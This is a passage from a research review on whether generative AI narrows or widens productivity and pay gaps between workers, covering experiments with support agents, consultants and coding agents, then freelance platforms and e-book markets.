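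With the assistant, new agents also caught up sooner, and those with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' who worked without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. As evidence, they found that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. When software failures cut off the assistant, agents who had used it still did better than before they had it, so they had learned something from it.

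Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that the AI model could do well, consultants who used it worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work more than 40 per cent better, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by about 43 per cent, and those in the upper half by 17 per cent.

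All four studies tested tools far less capable than those of late 2026. The support agents' assistant ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and Copilot ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The consultants used GPT-4, the most capable of the four, which OpenAI released in March 2023. None of these tools could complete a job on its own.

Some later experiments also found that AI narrowed the gap. Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, and had to work out the cause from several documents and propose a solution. Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree outscored people with less education by 0.55 standard deviations, which put the typical better-educated participant ahead of about 71 per cent of the less educated group. With an assistant built on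 OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the gap shrank to 0.14. Some gap remained, perhaps because the better-educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better.

Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. People who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and among the less educated they did slightly better. But among AI users, the better educated scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the less educated, so AI had made people's work more equal than their understanding of it.

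The gap can also narrow because the best workers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to a random group of the chat agents who handle its returns and refunds. Customer ratings rose for the weaker agents but fell for the top fifth, whose customers were also more likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant.

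### Studies in which stronger workers gained more

Nicholas Otis and co-authors tested an AI business mentor on 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask the mentor, which ran on GPT-4, anything over WhatsApp. On average it made no difference to their revenue. But Imas and Shukla (2026) report in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that revenue rose by over 15 per cent among owners who had been doing well and fell by roughly 8 per cent among those who had been struggling.

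There are two explanations for this split, and in both the owner's judgement decided whether the tool helped. Imas argues that the mentor gave both groups similar advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder and vaguer problems, where advice was less useful. According to *Ascension, for some*, the struggling owners followed generic suggestions such as advertising more, while the successful ones used the mentor to find solutions that suited their business, such as a new source of power during blackouts.

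Stronger participants also gained more from AI in a university debating competition that Roldán-Monés studied. Cruces and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well people could get value out of AI. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten studies of AI at work. The gap between workers narrowed in seven (writing, advertising copy, law, consulting, coding, customer support and taxi driving) and widened in three (running a business, debating and investment analysis). This count is only a rough guide, since the studies vary greatly in size and the taxi drivers' tool, which suggested routes, was not generative AI.

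Studies of programmers reach different conclusions about who gains most from AI, even when the tools are of the same kind. In field experiments by Kevin Cui and co-authors with 4,867 developers, those given access to an AI coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks. Less experienced developers used it more and gained more, according to MIT Sloan. Daniotti and co-authors tracked more than 160,000 developers and found the opposite. Cruces and colleagues report that in their data the gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of benefit for people early in their careers.

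*Who is using AI to code?* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Daniotti and co-authors, found that less experienced programmers used AI more than others did. Its data ran to the end of 2024, before coding agents were common. Cui's and Daniotti's results may differ because Cui's developers worked for an employer, with colleagues to set tasks and check the results, while Daniotti and co-authors counted contributions to shared code, where people have more freedom to choose what they work on. Neither study tests this explanation, though it would fit the Kenyan result.

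### What coding agents have changed

Coding agents shift developers' work towards deciding what to build and checking the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

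Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, 19 per cent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of other users' sessions.

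Knowing the problem mattered much more than having a programming job. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, and people in other jobs 29 per cent. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce counts as an expert on that task, even if she has never written code. The agent removes most of the disadvantage of not being a programmer and makes her knowledge of accounting more useful.

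*Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned guide to this research, treats the gap between novices and experts as evidence that agents widen inequality. Anthropic's figures can't show that, because nobody knows how the same people would have done without an agent. Someone who now succeeds in 15 per cent of sessions might have succeeded in none. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

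Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared the tools in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. Junior developers were more likely than senior ones to accept autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent, according to Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, which Cursor published. The difference was small, as an extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6 per cent higher acceptance rate, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. Acceptance rates also don't measure how much work developers get done.

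Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output directly, using GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers. They compared how three generations of AI tools affected commits, which are sets of code changes that a developer saves together. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The effects were larger for developers who had been less active. This could mean that AI narrows the gap between workers, but less active developers are not necessarily less skilled, since a senior engineer who spends most of the week in meetings may also commit little code.

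Two studies of salaried engineers found no clear difference by seniority in how much they gained from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that, at one company that had told its engineers to double their output, AI raised output by 27 per cent for ordinary engineers, 42 per cent for senior engineers and 39 per cent for the next grade up. The differences between these three grades could be due to chance. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained about 86 per cent. Imas describes a similar study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, in which senior engineers gained slightly more, but again the difference was not statistically reliable.

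Experience doesn't guarantee a gain either. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming. The tools dated from early 2025, and METR had trouble repeating the trial in 2026 because too many developers refused to work without AI, as *Who the Agent Rewards* recounts.

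The evidence therefore weakly suggests that agents help experienced developers more than beginners. A better test would randomly assign some beginners and some experts to use agents and the rest to work without them, but none of these studies did that.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who chose the task. Noy and Zhang, Peng and Cruces all told participants exactly what to produce, while the Kenyan owners had to decide which problem to work on, put it into words and act on the answer. Imas argues that AI narrows differences in skill when researchers decide these steps in advance, and tends to favour people with good judgement when participants decide for themselves.

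Using a tool that acts also takes different work from using one that advises. A support agent sees one suggested reply at a time and can compare it with the customer's question. A developer who hands a whole feature to a coding agent has to describe it well beforehand and check a lot of unfamiliar code afterwards. One Microsoft developer quoted in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) thought the tools suited senior people, who can split work into pieces and review each one, and doubted that juniors who "don't know what they don't know" could use them as effectively.

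Checking AI's work matters most where the AI is wrong. Dell'Acqua and co-authors also gave their consultants a task that looked much like the others but that GPT-4 could not do. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who did not. The lead author said people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Poor judgement can also spoil good AI drafts, as it did with the data scientists at IG.

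Heavy use of AI may also stop beginners from learning to check its output. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. The agent helped students finish the first task, but they understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it without help. Imas describes an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 developers used AI while learning a new programming library. Those who delegated most of the work scored below 40 per cent on a test afterwards, while those who asked for explanations or checked the output learned about as much as people without AI.

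Support agents, by contrast, kept some of their gains when the assistant failed. They wrote or approved every reply themselves, which may be why they learned from the assistant.

### How a gap can close and then reopen

Benzell and Myers offer a more formal explanation, which depends on how good the AI is compared with the workers in the study. In their simplest case a job has two tasks, and AI can do only the first. A worker's output is

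$$Y = \sqrt{\max(L_1, A)\times L_2}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the worker's skill at the two tasks and $A$ is the quality of the AI at the first. The worker uses AI only if it is better than she is.

Suppose the tasks are drafting a report and checking it. A senior analyst has a skill of 9 at both and a junior has a skill of 4 at both. The table shows what happens as AI gets better at drafting.

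| Quality of AI drafts | No AI | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior's output | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Senior's output | 9 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Gap | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Senior's lead | 125% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At first only the junior worker uses AI, so the gap in output between junior and senior narrows. Once AI drafts better than the senior worker does, both use it, and they differ only in how well they check its drafts. As the drafts improve, the better checker gains more from them, so the gap widens again.

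An experiment can therefore find that AI narrows the gap while the gap is already growing. With AI at 16, the gap is 4, smaller than the 5 without AI but larger than the 3 with the previous tool. Most experiments compare workers who have AI with workers who don't, so they would miss this change.

In percentage terms, the senior's lead falls to 50 per cent and stays there, because in the formula excellent drafting makes up for mediocre checking. If good drafting made up less for poor checking, the lead would climb back towards 125 per cent as AI improved. Software may be closer to the second case, since Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for the human effort needed at the next stage, such as reviewing code.

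The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose Ana scores 16 at drafting and 4 at checking, while Ben scores 4 and 9. Ana's output is 8 and Ben's is 6. An AI that drafts at 16 doubles Ben's output to 12 but leaves Ana's at 8, so he overtakes her. An AI that checks at 9 raises Ana's output to 12 but leaves Ben's at 6, so the gap triples. A study that reported only the size of the gap could miss a change in who is ahead.

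To see which case is more common, Benzell and Myers compared the maths and verbal test scores of 1,618 American workers. Workers who scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the other (a correlation of 0.61), and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. They suggest this is why most experiments have found that AI narrows the gap. The early tools were better than the weakest workers but not the best, and the weakest workers tended to be behind at everything. As the tools overtake the best workers, the gap could start to widen.

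Within a firm, workers' skills may offset each other instead. If a firm hires people of similar overall ability, someone who is weak at one task probably got the job by being strong at another. The same tool could then narrow gaps across a profession but widen them within a firm.

The model assumes that workers know when AI is better than they are. Alibaba's best agents and the BCG consultants on the misleading task evidently didn't. The model also leaves out skill at using AI. If the best workers are also better at using AI, as the chat logs from Argentina suggest, the gap will narrow less than the model predicts.

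### What task experiments can and cannot say about wages

Experiments of this kind isolate the effect of the tool by holding the workers and the job fixed, but pay depends partly on things that change outside the experiment. As in the logo model, capable newcomers can lower the income of everyone already in a trade, including the weaker workers whose output rose most. Brynjolfsson et al. and Dell'Acqua et al. studied only people who already had the job.

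Employers can also respond to AI by changing the job or whom they hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more of them, or might develop AI that replaces them. They had no data on wages or hiring, and say their study was not designed to show the effect on either.

Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, adds that these studies give everyone the same task, whereas real jobs differ. If AI raises the output of every consultant and no cleaner, the gap between consultants and cleaners widens even if junior consultants catch up with senior ones. Cruces and colleagues come closest to avoiding this problem, because they compared people with different levels of education. But they still gave everyone the same email to answer, and many of the less educated would not normally get a job answering such emails.

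Benzell and Myers accept that their model does not cover what happens after people change jobs and employers reorganise work. They also warn against extrapolating a trend from a single experiment, since a better tool can reverse the result. Task experiments can still show whether a less skilled person with AI could do a job to an acceptable standard, which is the first thing an employer would need to know before hiring one.

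### Who uses the tools

Even if all workers have access to AI, the gap between them can widen if the stronger ones use it more. At BCG, GPT-4 raised the scores of the stronger half of consultants by 17 per cent and those of the weaker half by 43 per cent. Suppose the two halves of a team start at 100 and 70 and make the same percentage gains. If everyone uses AI, the scores become 117 and 100, and the gap falls from 30 points to 17. If only the stronger half use it, the gap grows to 47. If all of the stronger half use it, the average gap widens unless at least 57 per cent of the weaker half do too.

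Outside experiments, people with advantages often use AI more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to tax records. Imas reports that those who took up ChatGPT were already earning more before it existed. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use it for work. Experience was an exception to the pattern, as each extra year lowered the chance of use by 0.6 points.

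Experienced staff seem more likely to try agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* found that when Microsoft introduced two coding agents in early 2026, junior engineers were less likely than mid-level engineers to try the Copilot agent. Engineers one grade above mid-level had about 22 per cent higher odds of trying it than mid-level engineers, but the two groups were about equally likely to keep using it once they had tried it. In Chen and Stratton's data, only about half of engineers had started using AI 18 months after their company bought it.

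Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the 20 countries with the highest use of Claude per person accounted for 48 per cent of all per-person use, up from 45 per cent in the previous report. Within the United States, use became slightly less concentrated, with the share of the ten heaviest-using states falling from 40 to 38 per cent. Claude is only one of several popular systems, so these figures may not hold for AI as a whole.

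Use also differs from what the exposure scores predict. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that the scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the set of scores. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores implied, possibly because many have modest technical skills. Studies that rely on exposure scores may therefore wrongly treat many of these workers as users.

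Imas says that cheaper tools and better training could spread AI use to the less experienced workers who gain most in experiments, or early users could build on their head start and make the gaps permanent. Some evidence suggests that employers can affect which happens. A single training session tripled daily use of AI among British women in research by Google, according to AEI's *Who Benefits from AI?*. In a BCG survey, 82 per cent of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, against 41 per cent of the rest, though firms with supportive leaders probably differ in other ways too. When Microsoft gave its own sales staff an AI assistant, use rose quickly and then collapsed because they had no time set aside to learn it. Use recovered only after the company changed how it managed the rollout.

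## What clients pay for in freelance markets

Clients on freelance platforms hire for one job at a time. Upwork shows them each freelancer's title, description, education, work history, ratings and hourly rate. All of these except the rate are human capital signals, meaning evidence of skill that a client can see before hiring. If AI is making skilled workers interchangeable, clients should rely less on these signals and more on price. The change should also appear sooner on these platforms than in salaried work, because clients can switch freelancers with every job.

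### The first losses

In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compare Upwork freelancers whose work the first popular AI tools could do, such as copyeditors and proofreaders, with those whose work the tools barely affected at the time, such as video editors and data-entry workers. After ChatGPT's release, the first group won about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Freelancers in image work had losses of the same size after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Because earnings fell by more than contracts, each contract probably brought in less.

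Within the same occupation, freelancers with better feedback and longer histories lost more contracts and earnings than others. Hui and his co-authors suggest that less experienced freelancers could now produce work of nearly the same quality, so clients saw less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. *From Producing to Validating* describes the evidence on top-rated freelancers as only suggestive. The data stop six to eight months after each release, when the losses were still growing.

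Clients also posted fewer jobs in the fields that ChatGPT could most easily automate, according to research by Demirci and co-authors cited in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026). These early results show that clients bought less, but not whether those who still hire have begun to treat freelancers as interchangeable. Siddiq and Zhang tried to answer that question.

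### Turning profiles into numbers

In March 2026, Siddiq and Zhang collected all 201,857 freelancer profiles they could find by searching Upwork. They kept the 49,610 people who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a field of work. These freelancers completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, but the contracts were spread very unevenly. Freelancers averaged just over two per quarter, yet about half won none in a given quarter.

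Siddiq and Zhang gave each field the AI exposure score of the closest occupation in Eloundou's list. They used the narrower version of the score, which counts only tasks a language model can speed up without extra software. Translation scores 0.8, article writing 0.6, accounting 0.2 and music production zero. The main results compare translation with a field that scores zero. The average freelancer's score is about a third of a translator's, so the implied effect is also about a third as large.

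Most of the information in a profile is free text, which an ordinary statistical model can't use. Siddiq and Zhang ran the text through a small language model that turns any passage into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the list for "logo designer" is close to the one for "brand artist" and far from the one for "tax accountant". This way, the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which words matter. As a check, they paired each freelancer with the one whose self-description had the most similar embedding. The two worked in the same broad field 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for random pairs.

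They then sorted the information into four groups:

- **Self-presentation:** title, description and skill tags
- **Credentials:** education, past employment and portfolio
- **Reputation:** ratings, badges, clients' comments and earlier contracts
- **Price:** the posted hourly rate

They fitted a model for each quarter that uses these four groups to predict how many contracts each freelancer will win. The models explain about a third of the variation.

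Siddiq and Zhang used Shapley values to divide the credit between the groups. Suppose the average freelancer wins two contracts a quarter. The model predicts that Maria will win five if it uses only her reputation, three if it uses only her price, and five if it uses both. Reputation adds three contracts if it goes into the model first and two if it goes in after price, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Price adds one contract if it goes in first and none if it goes in after reputation, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to three, the difference between Maria's prediction and the average freelancer's two contracts. They made the same calculation with all four groups, using the logarithm of the number of contracts, and tracked how the values changed after ChatGPT's release.

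They also ran two tests on the contracts. First, they split freelancers into halves by how much their signals had raised their predicted demand before ChatGPT, and checked whether the stronger half's advantage shrank more in exposed fields. Second, they split freelancers by hourly rate and checked whether work moved towards the cheaper half.

| Most exposed field compared with an unexposed one | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
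|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three groups of signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Advantage of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Advantage of freelancers with higher rates | −3.2% (not statistically significant) | −7.9% |

The three groups of signals lost similar amounts, and every effect was larger in the last year of data. Siddiq and Zhang interpret the combined results as evidence of commoditisation. Work moved towards cheap freelancers. If clients had begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality, price would also have become a better predictor, but work would have moved towards expensive freelancers.

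### How strong the evidence is

The 7.8 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. A Shapley value here measures how many contracts the model attributes to a group of signals, so when contracts fall, the four values together have to fall by about as much. Siddiq and Zhang accept this and argue that what matters is which values fall. But a translator's title, degree and past contracts all show that she is a translator, while her hourly rate doesn't. If clients bought less translation but chose between translators exactly as before, the model would predict fewer contracts for people with such profiles and attribute the loss to those three groups of signals. This wouldn't explain the small rise in the value for price, which could come from a shift towards cheaper freelancers across the whole platform, if translators and writers charge less than average.

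The tests on contracts avoid this problem, but the one on strong profiles has another. If one freelancer drops from nine contracts a quarter to six and another from three to two, both have lost a third of their work. Yet on the scale Siddiq and Zhang use, the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, the gap between them narrows by about 7 per cent. Freelancers who had no contracts can't lose any, which narrows the gap further. Part of the strong freelancers' lost advantage would therefore appear even if clients' preferences hadn't changed. This affects the price test less, because expensive and cheap freelancers win more similar numbers of contracts.

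To check whether chance could produce their results, Siddiq and Zhang also shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 fields 2,000 times. In the last year of data, 17 per cent of shuffles produced a change in the strong freelancers' advantage at least as large as the real one, and 12 per cent did so for the price gap. Both changes appeared together, in the expected direction, in only 0.5 per cent of shuffles. But requiring two fairly ordinary results to occur together makes them look rare, so the separate figures are the safer guide.

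Some of the exposure scores are odd. Graphic design and logo design score zero and illustration 0.05, because a language model alone doesn't draw. Hui and his co-authors found that image generators had already reduced work for such freelancers in 2022, so some of the comparison group was also losing work to AI, which would make the estimated effects too small. General software development scores only 0.05, although coding agents have since taken over much of the programming. In practice, the results mostly show how translators and writers fared compared with designers, programmers and sound engineers.

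Each profile also appears only as it stood in March 2026, so a freelancer who cut her rate from $60 to $30 in 2024 is recorded at $30 for the whole period. If the cut helped her keep her clients, work would seem to have moved to a cheaper freelancer when the same person had lowered her price. Siddiq and Zhang think this matters little, because on hourly contracts (39 per cent of the total) the rates that freelancers earned before ChatGPT closely matched the rates they posted in 2026. One person's rate typically varied by about $8 over time, while posted rates varied by about $46 between people. Profile descriptions may have changed more, since freelancers could have used AI to rewrite them. Reputation is less of a problem, because Siddiq and Zhang rebuilt it for every quarter from dated contracts and reviews.

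The study's data leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026. If those who lost the most work were the most likely to leave, demand fell by more than the study's estimate. If weaker freelancers left more often than stronger ones, the weaker ones who remain are unusually successful, and the gap between the two groups would seem to shrink for that reason alone. The data also leaves out anyone who joined after 2022, including newcomers whom AI helped enter a trade.

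The mix of clients and jobs may also have changed, and Siddiq and Zhang couldn't follow individual clients to check. If the clients who cared most about quality now translate their simple documents with ChatGPT, and those who still hire translators mostly want a low price, clients as a group would seem more sensitive to price even if no individual client's preferences had changed.

The study is still the best direct test of commoditisation because it runs into 2026 and covers every field on a large platform. Its most persuasive result is a moderate shift towards cheaper freelancers since April 2025. But contract counts leave out what each contract pays, so a freelancer who replaces ten $100 jobs with two $1,000 jobs would appear to have lost most of her work.

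### Bigger projects at almost the same hourly rate

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by two companies with relevant data, compares the size of jobs in Upwork postings that involve AI and postings that don't. A posting counts as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output. Typical examples are building a chatbot into an app and producing a video from AI-generated clips.

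For fixed-price projects, clients offered budgets about 70 per cent higher when the work involved AI. Among postings in the same field and month, the difference was 52 per cent. For hourly work, the same comparison reduced the difference in posted rates from 9 per cent to 1.5 per cent, but freelancers on AI-related contracts worked 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days. If fixed-price AI projects differ from other projects in the same way, the extra hours and slightly higher rate would make them 43 per cent more expensive, which is most of the 52 per cent.

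Clients pay more for AI-related work mostly because they buy more of it. Freelancers who can do this work sell more hours, but at about the same hourly rate as other work in their field. Apparently enough people can do it to keep its price close to that of ordinary work. AI-related projects are somewhat broader, averaging 3.35 tasks against 3.19 for other projects, and they more often combine tasks that clients rarely bought together before. These unusual combinations make up 8.4 per cent of task pairs in AI-related jobs and 2.4 per cent in others.

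Chin and colleagues say that their comparisons are descriptive. Clients with larger projects may be more likely to ask for AI. The budgets are what clients offered, not what they paid, and longer contracts don't mean more work in total if there are fewer of them. A stable hourly rate can hide a falling price per job. If AI halves the time a product description takes, a writer on the same hourly rate earns half as much for it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* draws this conclusion from its interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers. Once clients use the same tools as freelancers, they know how fast the work can go and base the price on that.

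The report also finds that fields where people used ChatGPT heavily relative to the amount of freelance work mostly lost share on Upwork, while those where they used it lightly mostly gained. This pattern held in 43 of 63 fields. Postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, while video and animation gained share. Research by Yiu and co-authors, cited by Chin and colleagues, finds that freelancers in fields exposed to AI have been bidding for more valuable contracts and moving away from their old specialities, though their existing skills limit how far they can move.

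All six authors work for OpenAI or Upwork, and both companies have an interest in these findings. OpenAI sells the tools that might replace freelancers, and Upwork earns money when clients hire them, so both gain if people believe that AI changes freelance work more than it destroys it. PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026) reports that Upwork has also built its marketplace into leading AI tools. The authors did publish the unflattering figures on content writing, but they mostly give shares of postings, not totals, and the comparison with content writing implies that the total fell.

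### Fewer clients, who spend more each

The totals Upwork reports to investors have been falling. Clients spent $966.4 million on the platform in the second quarter of 2026, 3.6 per cent less than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. In the third quarter they spent $914 million (Upwork, 2026). The company's revenue that quarter was $186 million (Upwork, 2026), down about 8 per cent from $201.7 million a year earlier (Upwork, 2025).

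Upwork says its business is moving towards "higher-value, more complex work and larger clients". Spending per active client rose by 5 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to a record $5,230, and had risen for eight quarters in a row. Over the same year, the number of active clients fell by 4 per cent, to 763,000. Average spending can rise even when no client spends more. If the clients who left Upwork had been spending next to nothing, their departure alone would have raised the average by just over 4 per cent, which is most of the increase.

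Upwork has said that about 10 per cent of spending on its platform goes on work that AI could more easily automate. In August 2026, its chief executive, Hayden Brown, blamed the weak quarter on this work disappearing faster than expected. That is consistent with the market losing small, simple jobs first. It doesn't show that freelancers earn more per job, since Upwork's average is per client, and one client may hire many people.

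### When every application looks tailored

Freelancers also have to persuade clients to hire them, usually with a short written proposal. Before AI, a proposal that dealt with the details of a job took some effort, so it showed that the applicant had read the posting and cared about it. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 account, such a signal works if it is easier for good workers to send than for bad ones, so that only good workers find it worth sending. AI can write a tailored proposal for anyone in seconds.

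Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what this did to hiring on Freelancer.com, another large platform. They used about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant understood the goal of the job. Questions about whether the proposal was tailored to the job counted double, and pasted-in old proposals got no points on them.

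Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of winning as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By the spring of 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Before ChatGPT, winners with better proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but afterwards they weren't. Among proposals that freelancers wrote with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored slightly lower.

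Clients relied more on reputation instead. Before ChatGPT, they valued a given improvement in an applicant's reputation score as much as a $27.96 cut in her bid. Afterwards, they valued the same improvement as much as a $46.24 cut. They gave price about the same weight as before. The lowest bidder won 24 per cent of awarded jobs before and 16 per cent after, partly because the average number of applicants per job rose from 29 to 63. The average winning bid fell by less than 5 per cent, from $113 to $108. Clients do not seem to have chosen mainly on price, at least for small coding jobs up to mid-2024.

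Galdin and Silbert then used clients' behaviour before ChatGPT to simulate the same market with no written proposals. Clients hired the most able fifth of applicants 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent. More able freelancers tend to have slightly higher costs, so less able rivals underbid them when they can't show their ability. Clients were about as well off, because lower wages made up for worse hires. The simulation suggests how far a real market might move towards one in which clients can't tell Clara from an entrant.

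The simulation probably overstates the damage so far, because real proposals had lost much but not all of their value by 2024. The model also has no direct measure of ability, and estimates it largely from how long applicants spent on their proposals, typically a minute or two. The claim that clients can't find able people by other means depends on that estimate.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2026, first released in 2025), Cui, Dias and Ye studied Freelancer.com's introduction of its AI tool in April 2023. Only paying members above a certain level could use the tool, and clients couldn't see who had. The researchers examined about 5.8 million bids made over eight months for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured how closely the wording of each cover letter matched the job posting.

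Freelancers with access to the tool wrote better-matched letters, and those who had written the most generic letters improved the most. But the link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the client fell by 52 per cent. It fell by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it, so freelancers who wrote their own letters lost out too. Clients who had recently hired on the platform became more sceptical than new clients. The link between reputation and a reply grew by 22 per cent, but reputation did not matter more in the final choice of whom to hire. Wages and clients' sensitivity to price didn't change.

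Revising the AI's letter still seemed to help. Most people sent it with little or no editing, but a given person was more likely to get a job when she spent longer revising the draft. This may be partly because people take more care over jobs that suit them.

AI is weakening other hiring signals too, according to studies that Siddiq and Zhang review. Cowgill and co-authors found that AI makes screening less accurate because it improves the look of cover letters and narrows the difference between experts and novices. Wiles and Horton found that clients who draft job postings with AI write more generic ones, which give applicants less information. Xu and co-authors found that when employers use AI to screen applicants, it favours CVs that the same model wrote.

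### Is reputation worth more or less?

The findings on reputation conflict less than they seem to. Both studies of Freelancer.com found that reputation became more useful to applicants, while Siddiq and Zhang found that on Upwork it lost about as much weight as self-presentation did.

The Freelancer.com study measured who won each job that clients posted, while the Upwork study measured how many contracts a freelancer won in a quarter, which also depends on how many jobs were available. Reputation can therefore matter more in each hiring decision even as top-rated freelancers win fewer contracts. Suppose clients post 100 translation jobs and top-rated translators win 60 of them. If clients later post only 80 jobs but rely more on ratings, top-rated translators might win 70 per cent of them, or 56.

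The Freelancer.com studies also cover different fields, coding and internet marketing, which have low exposure scores in Siddiq and Zhang's data and so mostly fall in their comparison group. If reputation became more valuable to programmers and stayed the same for translators, their method would show a decline in its value for translators, the exposed group.

Dates may matter too, because the Freelancer.com data end in September 2023 and July 2024, while the effects on Upwork were largest after April 2025. Clients may have turned to reputation when cover letters stopped helping them choose, then cared less about it as AI made freelancers' work more alike. This explanation would be the most worrying for skilled freelancers, but nobody has tested it.

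Part of reputation's gain may come from how Freelancer.com displays applications. The platform ranks them largely by reputation, so a client with 63 applicants instead of 29 may stop reading sooner. Galdin and Silbert tried to allow for this by counting only applications that the client had probably seen, and still found a gain for reputation. But a high place on the list may help even among those applications.

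Reputation probably became more useful for winning coding and marketing jobs up to mid-2024, but nobody yet knows whether the same is true for translators and writers in 2026. To find out, researchers would need to see all the applicants for each translation job in 2026, along with the prices and ratings the client saw.

If clients do rely more on reputation, newcomers will suffer most, because they have no history to show. People who had never won a job on Freelancer.com sent 13 per cent of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample before ChatGPT and 21 per cent afterwards. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift could favour established freelancers over newcomers. AI may then help beginners do the work while making it harder for them to get a first job.

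## Books, images, music and apps: does a flood of cheap work spread sales or concentrate them?

Novelists, photographers and musicians can put finished work on sale without first persuading a client to hire them, but they have to get noticed among everything else on sale. AI has greatly increased the number of competing works. The extra supply could reduce sales of the typical work, concentrate sales in a few works, or do both. Many of these markets were already very unequal, so AI's effect has to be judged by how they have changed since it arrived.

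### Amazon's e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted the English-language e-books that appear on Amazon each month. The number held at about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books grew most, and their busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many as their busiest month of 2022. Books on education and teaching didn't grow.

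To find out how many of these books AI had helped to write, they ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023. The share of new books with AI text reached 30 per cent during 2023, 45 per cent during 2024 and more than 60 per cent during 2025. These shares are close to what we would expect if AI accounted for all the growth in releases, which suggests that the detector works well.

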